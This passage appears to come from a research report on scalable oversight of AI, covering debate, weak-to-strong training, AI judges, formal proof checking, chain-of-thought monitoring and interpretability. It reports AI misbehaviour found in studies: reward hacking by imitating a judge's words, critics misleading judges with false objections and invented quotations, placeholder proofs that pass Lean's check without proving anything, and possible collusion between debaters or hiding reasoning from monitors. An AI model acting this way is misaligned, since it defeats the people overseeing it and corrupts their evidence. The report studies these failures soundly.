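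Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since no real AI has unlimited computing power and human judges make mistakes. Debate also needs some fact that the debaters can't fake. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In the 2018 experiment, the debaters revealed individual pixels of an image, which were always genuine, to a judge that had to classify it. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

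### When the honest side can't find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half contains the error. That may take more computing power than any real system has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one.

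For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime even when finding its factors is practically impossible. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime and divide the claim into 100 parts, each stating that the number has no factors in a certain range. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false. If only one is false and the honest debater has to guess which, it has a 1% chance of being right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Such arguments arose without prompting in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

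Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a fix in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version, the debater with the right answer can expect the higher payoff even if its computing power is limited. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so debate loses much of its brevity.

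The 2025 protocol keeps debates short by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

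An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, a condition they call stability. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If the estimator gives each one a 99% chance, the chance that all of them hold is only

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

An argument of this kind can be correct and still lose. A program supported by many overlapping tests suits the protocol better, because doubt about any one test matters little. If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects it, even if it is true, to avoid the risk of accepting a false claim.

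An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it with a sounder definition. The theorem still assumes idealised debaters and judges, so experiments are needed to find out what happens with real ones.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training does without a debate. A weaker model labels examples, mistakes included, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Burns and colleagues introduced this as a test of scalable oversight in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with the weak model in the place of a human supervisor. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

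gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is what the stronger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, then

(70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are irregular. If a caseworker mislabels a random tenth of benefit claims, a model may learn the rule behind the other nine-tenths without learning the mistakes. But if the caseworker always misreads the rule about carers, the model will probably learn the misreading. Irving and colleagues similarly wrote that supervised learning can go beyond its training data only by removing unsystematic errors.

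The measure has two weaknesses for an overseer. It can make a tiny improvement look large. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a student that scores 61% has recovered half of the gap. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, so nobody can compute the measure for work that humans can't check.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

Developers increasingly use one model to mark another's work during training, because human marking is slow and expensive. If the judge accepts wrong answers, training will reinforce them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's solutions correctly. They used five pairs of models, 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

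In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model wrote a solution and defended it. In the debate condition, a critic based on the same model also said whether it agreed with the solution, and why. Debate improved the judge's score by about 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judges that improved mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions.

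Elasky and colleagues found that pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the correct post-debate verdicts they reviewed, the judges that benefited had worked through the solution themselves at least 91% of the time. One judge that did not benefit had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it mostly summarised the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an organisation could check both conditions before it relies on an AI critic.

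Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rounds, so one independent critique may be enough when the judge only has to label an answer.

Better labels don't guarantee better training, because a model can learn to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on contest-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a fixed, weaker model. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

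With the judge alone, the model's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. The model had learned to include text that posed as the judge's or a critic's words, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy by about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but their baseline is the result with the judge alone. The last column of the table instead uses the judge's own accuracy of 66.7% as the baseline, as in weak-to-strong training.

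| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Gap recovered from the judge-only result | Gap recovered from the judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 0% | 56% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 45% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

The judge's feedback therefore took the model well beyond the judge's ability even without a debate. The more valuable result is that accuracy under debate held up as training continued, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

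This success depended on restraining the critic. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training probably produces manipulation of the judge by default. They discuss a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made answers more accurate but also taught the critic to mislead the judge with false objections.

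They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level of a normal judge with one critique. A reply did not help the normal judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. Extra rounds may be worth adding mainly when the judge is too weak to work through the problem.

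### Cooperation instead of contest

Debate rewards a system for winning, and a system can sometimes win by being persuasive instead of right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative based on human mediation. Two AI consultants start with different answers and look for the main point causing their disagreement. Each may then keep its own answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

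On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. In this design, one of the two starting answers is correct, so a judge guessing at random would score about 50%. Debate therefore didn't help the judges here, perhaps because they couldn't follow either side.

A simplified version of the formula that Jiang and colleagues derive shows where the improvement comes from:

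judge's accuracy ≈ P(both agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge then picks the right side. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 55% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25%, and still disagree in 20%. A judge who can only guess would be right in 55 + 20 × 0.5 = 65% of cases. A perfect judge would be right in 75%, so most of the result depends on the consultants.

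That makes the method useful when the systems are honest but risky otherwise. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If both had the same hidden fault, they would agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would have little reason to question it. A hospital could reasonably use this method to settle a disagreement between two diagnostic tools it already trusts, but it would be a poor way to find out whether to trust them.

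### People and AI models as judges

All of these methods need a judge who changes their mind for good reasons. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 participants answered questions on which the AI, a version of GPT-4, was correct 75% of the time. Someone who always accepted its answer would score 75%, so an oversight method is worthwhile only if it does better.

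Half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the AI. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. It is hard for such a method to improve overall accuracy because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. A loss of three percentage points on the questions the AI got right would cancel a gain of nine points on the questions it got wrong.

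In the second study, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had done better than people alone or the model alone. They concluded that the participants had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

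Debate did better in a recent test that included people who began with false beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read an exchange and chose again. Each debate was between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments were designed so that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

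| How people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group votes after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after debates were statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. These results are good evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence that one person who reads a debate can be relied on to judge correctly.

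People's confidence after a debate also predicted their accuracy. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and review the others further, but only about 28% of judgments reached that level, so it would have to review most cases.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger AI models were usually more accurate than people both before and after debates when Carro and colleagues had not given them false beliefs, presumably because they already knew many of the facts. This left them less to gain from a debate. The paper's title could therefore give the wrong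 impression that people made better judges than AI.

Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven brought no reliable improvement. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. This is some evidence against the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, though the pattern reversed in panels of different models.

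An AI judge may also need to assess work without a remembered answer to rely on, such as a plan for a new experiment. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw usually changed about 2% of the text. AI judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder version each time.

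Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would have given 25%. Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific or closer to common practice. The score somewhat understates the judge's ability because some pairs were invalid and because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a group of models found easy. People who checked a sample estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so a perfect judge that guessed on the rest would score about 90%.

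Overseers can easily spot some unreliable verdicts by having the AI judge compare each pair in both orders and checking whether its answer changes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was right in 66% of individual comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It was therefore right in exactly one order for about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs, and wrong in both for about 11%. An overseer who sent every inconsistent verdict to a person would have far fewer errors left to catch, but that person would have to review nearly half of the pairs.

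Real reviews are harder than this test, in which the judge knew that one of the two designs was worse. A reviewer usually sees a single design and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

### Ratings for overseers

These experiments test particular pairs of models, and a planner would like to know what happens as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In each of four games, models received one rating as an overseer and another as the system that tries to defeat oversight. If the overseer's rating is O and the other system's is S, then

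chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer whose rating is 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a measure of general ability based on users' preferences between chatbots. They expected skill at a game to rise in a straight line with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model can't play properly, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. On the upper plateau, it already plays as well as the game allows, as any competent adult does at noughts and crosses.

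If AI keeps improving, the slope of this line matters more than its starting point. In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at defeating the judge as debaters. In another game, Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the system being overseen more than it helped the overseer. Two tasks that look equally safe today can therefore become unequally safe as models improve.

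### Chains of overseers

If the gap between a person and an advanced AI is too wide, a chain of smaller steps might cross it. The person checks a slightly more capable system, which then helps to check a better one, and so on. The weakness of this plan is that every step has to succeed. If each of five independent steps has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a chance of

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

For a 90% chance overall, each step would need to succeed about 98% of the time. A company that repeated the five-step chain for its next generation of systems would have only about a 35% chance of succeeding both times.

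But smaller steps are also easier, so there is a best number of steps. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able. The formula then gives these results.

| Number of steps | Overseer's lead in each step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
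|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Without the 400-point advantage, one step would have a 1% chance of success and two steps would have a slightly lower chance. A chain can therefore help only when the task favours the overseer.

Engels and colleagues applied this method to their four games. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would win half the time. All four figures come from lines fitted to the experiments, and the chances fall further as the gap grows.

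Real chains may also violate the assumption that steps are independent. If a faulty overseer approves a system with the same fault, that system may then approve others, and every later check would look successful.

### From artificial gaps to real ones

Researchers test oversight methods on tasks with known answers so that they can score the results. They use a judge who is weaker than the system and can't see the answers. The results are more likely to carry over to work that humans can't check if this artificial gap between judge and system closely resembles the real one.

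Some early debate experiments poorly imitated the gap in ability between a stronger AI and its judge. Researchers often let the debaters read a passage that they hid from the judge, but quoting evidence to someone who hasn't seen it is much easier than explaining an idea they can't understand. Debate helped in these tests, though Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too.

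Newer experiments pair stronger models with weaker judges, but the gaps in ability may still be too narrow. In one of the programming pairs in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model solved 74% of the problems and its judge solved 65%. The gaps were wider on the grid puzzles, where the stronger model in one pair solved 62.5% and its judge solved 12.5%, and debate helped there too. This is encouraging, but the judge could test a proposed rule against the examples in the puzzle, and a gap in solving ability is much less harmful when the judge can check the answer.

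The judges in the training experiments also resemble the systems they supervise. Kenton and colleagues point out that their two models have similar designs and training data, whereas people and a superhuman AI might misunderstand each other in quite different ways. They add that companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the experiment more realistic. A company that did this would have a chain of overseers and the risks that come with one.

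Experiments can imitate a gap in ability more easily than a motive to deceive. Engels and colleagues told ordinary models to act deceptively, which may not resemble a system that has learned to deceive during training. Kenton and colleagues instructed their models to give wrong answers and found that training on the debate rewards overrode the instruction, though they call this a fairly mild test. Two copies of an advanced system also may not oppose each other in a debate. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case debate would no longer work as a safeguard.

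Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. If a judge summarises a critic's claims instead of checking them when the gap is small, it is unlikely to do better when the gap is larger. A success shows only that a method can work under favourable conditions, including a task where the argument rests on checkable facts.

How far an overseer can rely on such a success depends mainly on whether their own task has those facts. A software team can settle a dispute between two AI reviewers by running the disputed code, even if nobody on the team could have written the program. A company seeking advice on a ten-year strategy can check some of the claims behind the advice, such as last year's sales, but not the judgement that combines them. For the dementia drugs, a debate might reveal a misquoted study or a dangerous interaction that the doctor can look up. If both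 sides agree about the existing evidence but disagree about what will happen in forty years, more debate can't provide the missing evidence.

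## Relying on results and reasoning that people cannot follow

Even when nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, an overseer may be able to find out whether its answer is right. A computer can check a proof, and a trial can test a drug. Researchers can read what a model writes while it works, look inside the network, or try to learn what the system knows. These methods provide different kinds of evidence. Overseers can use several of them on some tasks but almost none on others, such as judging the dementia drugs.

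### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments. In Lean, a popular proof assistant, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however long it is, so people can rely on a proof from an AI they neither trust nor understand.

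Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a benefits office wants proof that its software never stops a payment without first sending two warnings. A programmer writes this formally as "everyone whose payment has stopped has two warnings on file". Software that stops the payment and sends both warnings a second later would satisfy this statement. A theorem can also be empty because its conditions never hold, as in a valid proof that every bridge with a negative length is safe.

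A person therefore has to read the formal statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions, which is far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who only wants to know whether the ten results are true can skip most of it and study the formal statements.

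People checking a formal proof need to examine its assumptions as carefully as the statement it proves. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise the disproof in Lean. The first used an automated system. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's check but proved nothing. Another team completed the formalisation by listing the two deepest results as unproven assumptions. That is reasonable if mathematicians have already established those results, but only a reader who knows the subject can tell whether they have.

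### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published more AI-written mathematics than anyone could check by reading. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and it released the 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Lean versions of the proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

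OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) writes that the three came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

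Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

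If 400 manuscripts still need reading and each takes an expert a week, checking them all would take one person about eight years. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

Mathematicians disagree about how readable the papers are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better, and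 Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The result simplified his research by removing technical difficulties, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof, which had not yet been verified. If it is wrong, he may also have to discard anything he builds on it, as happened with the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error.

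OpenAI took less responsibility for these results than for its earlier ones. In August it helped prepare the ten manuscripts and accepted responsibility for their correctness. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without formal proofs might contain errors, leaving readers to find any mistakes.

Readers can do this only if they have the proof. Later in October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until they release it, everyone else has to rely on the word of OpenAI and the five physicists.

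### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

A formal proof can also differ from the paper that it is supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). But the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the false version equals −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to translate this argument into Lean, and it produced a correct proof by using the right factors. Lean accepted the translation, so a user who saw only that the check had succeeded might have believed that the original argument was sound.

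They found similar differences in OpenAI's most prominent proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. At one point, the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives (rates of change) of another function than appear in the result. The closest statement in the Lean code is weaker because it requires five. At another point, the paper and the code give different bounds and different arguments for them.

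None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Someone who only needs to know that the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof, provided its final statement is the right one. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative result elsewhere has to check it separately. Much of a proof's value is in methods that other people can reuse, and those may be in the unchecked part.

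Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than deciding whether a program will eventually stop, which no program can always do. Like the other impossibility results, this one concerns methods that must work for every possible text, so it does not rule out checking a particular paper. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the four-versus-five difference in under four minutes.

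*Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, proposes a way to make such comparisons easier. The writer of a formal proof would give each concept and lemma the same name it has in a detailed written proof, so that a reader could compare them one by one. The paper acknowledges that matching structures still wouldn't prove that the two proofs mean the same thing.

Park wants AI systems to present the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check. This would work well for some parts of a decision. For example, a hospital could ask for proof that its dosing software never exceeds a drug's listed maximum dose. But the proof would not show that the listed maximum was right. Park points out that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

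### Testing what happens

Most of an overseer's questions are about the world, and a proof about the world is only as reliable as the facts it starts from. Nobody can prove from axioms that a drug prevents dementia, so medical researchers test outcomes instead. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully understand how they work. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown when trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

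In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so a large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the drug. This works equally well whether a chemist or an AI proposed the drug. The trial establishes the average effect of one fixed treatment on people like the participants, during the time researchers followed them.

A trial may easily miss a rare harm. If n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular injury, the highest rate p that still fits this result at 95% confidence is given by

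(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A drug trial of 3,000 people that found no cases of liver failure is compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, about 1,000 could suffer liver failure.

A different problem is that some effects appear only after a trial has ended. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to try to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it, which a trial that ended at birth could not have found.

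Researchers often try to save time by measuring an early sign of the outcome they care about, but a treatment that improves the sign can leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a sign of danger after a heart attack. Yet in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on these drugs as on a placebo. The dementia drugs might similarly improve a blood test at fifty without preventing dementia at eighty.

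Outcome testing is also a poor guide to actions that nobody can undo or repeat. A government can try a new school timetable in 50 schools and go back to the old one if it fails. But if it released engineered mosquitoes on half a continent, they could spread to the other half, which would then no longer be a fair comparison.

An AI adviser is harder to test than a drug, because its advice changes from case to case while a drug stays the same. By the formula above, the disaster rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 recommendations without a disaster, and even this limit applies only if future cases resemble past ones. A record of good advice on blood pressure gives a doctor little reason to trust the AI's advice on an unprecedented combination of drugs for dementia.

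*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) adds two problems that grow with a system's ability. The system's actions may change the world so much that people can't work out what would have happened without it. A very capable system may also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. An overseer can reduce the second problem by choosing some measures independently and hiding them from the system, though this gets harder as the system gets better at guessing them.

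### Reading what the model writes

An overseer who can't wait for the outcome can look for warning signs in the model's chain of thought. Tomek Korbak and a large group of colleagues from AI companies and research organisations argued for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Current language models can do only a limited amount of calculation between words, so on a hard enough task they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people do in long division. A plan to cheat that takes many steps is therefore likely to leave traces in the text, where a person or another AI can find them.

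An AI's written reasoning is better evidence of what the system is trying to do than of whether its answer is correct. A doctor might read the reasoning behind the dementia drugs and find no sign that the AI was trying to please the manufacturer, but that wouldn't show that the drugs work.

A clean chain of thought is also weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Korbak and colleagues call chain-of-thought monitoring fragile. If developers reward only correct results, the text may drift away from ordinary language. If they penalise suspicious passages, a model may learn to leave those out without changing its behaviour. Future systems might also reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the text, and to consider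 the results when deciding how to train and release a model.

These concerns already apply to current systems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Astra can probably also do much longer tasks than GPT-5.5 without writing anything down. The two changes may have different causes, but a model that can do more without writing down its reasoning can also follow a longer plan that people cannot see.

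People outside the company often can't read the reasoning. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, for 372 groups of results. A summary can help a mathematician see where an idea came from, but it may omit the passage a monitor would need.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal calculations, which could reveal reasoning that the model never writes down. Park describes a well-known success. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as the hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They then took the network apart and found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. This relies on identities such as

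cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network learned this method without being taught it, and had not memorised the answers. Anyone who understands the method can see why it also works for pairs of numbers that the researchers never tested, which they could not tell from a list of correct answers.

But the researchers could recognise the method only because they already knew the mathematics. Park takes this as a reason to keep training mathematicians. It also suggests a limit on interpretability, since a network that used an unknown kind of mathematics would be much harder to understand, even if researchers could see every number in it.

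The largest models are also harder to explain. Rost notes that current methods work on commercial models but identify individual features (internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts) instead of explaining whole decisions. This is enough for some purposes. For example, if a hospital's pneumonia detector relied on the type of scanner, researchers could reveal the problem by finding a "portable scanner" feature that strongly affected the diagnosis. But failing to find one would not show that the diagnosis was sound, because the researchers might have missed another shortcut.

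### Teaching people what the system knows

If people can learn from a superhuman system, they can come to follow some of its reasoning. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, then kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples.

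Four top grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first.

Four people is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of improving, all four would improve about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much.

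Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. AlphaZero can produce any number of examples, and its strength gives the grandmasters good reason to take its moves seriously. The students were also among the best players in the world. A medical AI might have found a real pattern in the records of a million patients, but a doctor who studied 20 examples could infer a false one, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

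Mathematicians have done something similar with the Erdős disproof. Nine of them, including the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, published a companion paper on the day of OpenAI's announcement. They checked the argument, simplified it and put it into a form that others could use. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation.

This is a good answer to the claim that people can only watch while machines do mathematics. But the nine mathematicians worked on a single proof, and the October release contained hundreds. Doing the same for each proof would take far more experts.

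Park warns that the United States is losing the people who could do this work. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park blames budget cuts, university restructuring and the idea that nobody needs to pay people for work that machines can do. Park distinguishes proofs, which are products, from understanding, an ability that takes years of training and that a country can't rebuild in an emergency.

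The figures come from an essay that argues for more funding, and most of the cuts it describes were not caused by AI. The warning is still plausible, because each theorem an AI proves makes training mathematicians look less necessary for producing theorems, though it may be more necessary for understanding them. An organisation that plans to learn from its AI therefore has to keep employing people skilled enough to do so.

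### Justification and accountability

An overseer may have good evidence that a system is usually right but be unable to follow its reasons. Such evidence may be enough for someone who wants advice. Rost argues that it isn't enough when the system has authority over people, even if the system tries to do its job and a constitution limits its powers.

Reasoning can be opaque without being incomprehensible. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned Wisconsin judges' use of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could inspect it because its method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it, with warnings about its limitations, but not to let it determine the sentence. COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical model, so an expert could have followed it if the company had disclosed its method.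 Disclosure would not help with a system whose reasoning no human could follow.

Rost relies here on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that governments must be able to justify their power with reasons citizens can assess. On this view, a government has not justified a decision if it can't explain it in terms its citizens could follow, however good the results are.

Accountability has a related problem. Its three parts are that people can see what an institution does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if it does badly. For central banks, these parts work as separate checks. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else.

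All three checks depend on overseers who can judge the institution's performance for themselves. If overseers lose that ability, the checks fail together, and having three is no better than having one, just as a second reviewer doesn't help if they always miss the same errors as the first.

New measures of performance might not solve this. If only the system is capable enough to judge whether a measure reflects what people value, its overseers would need its help to decide how to evaluate it.

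A common reply is that institutions already rely on experts whom very few people can follow. Hardly any patients understand an anaesthetist's decisions, and most citizens could not explain how a central bank sets interest rates. The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a supporting principle, that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its instructions act more successfully on reasons they already have than they otherwise would. On this principle, people need to be able to judge the authority's record, but they don't need to understand how it reached its instructions.

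The reply is convincing where results are frequent and easy to see, as with weather forecasts. In such cases, requiring people to understand every step would deprive them of good advice for little benefit.

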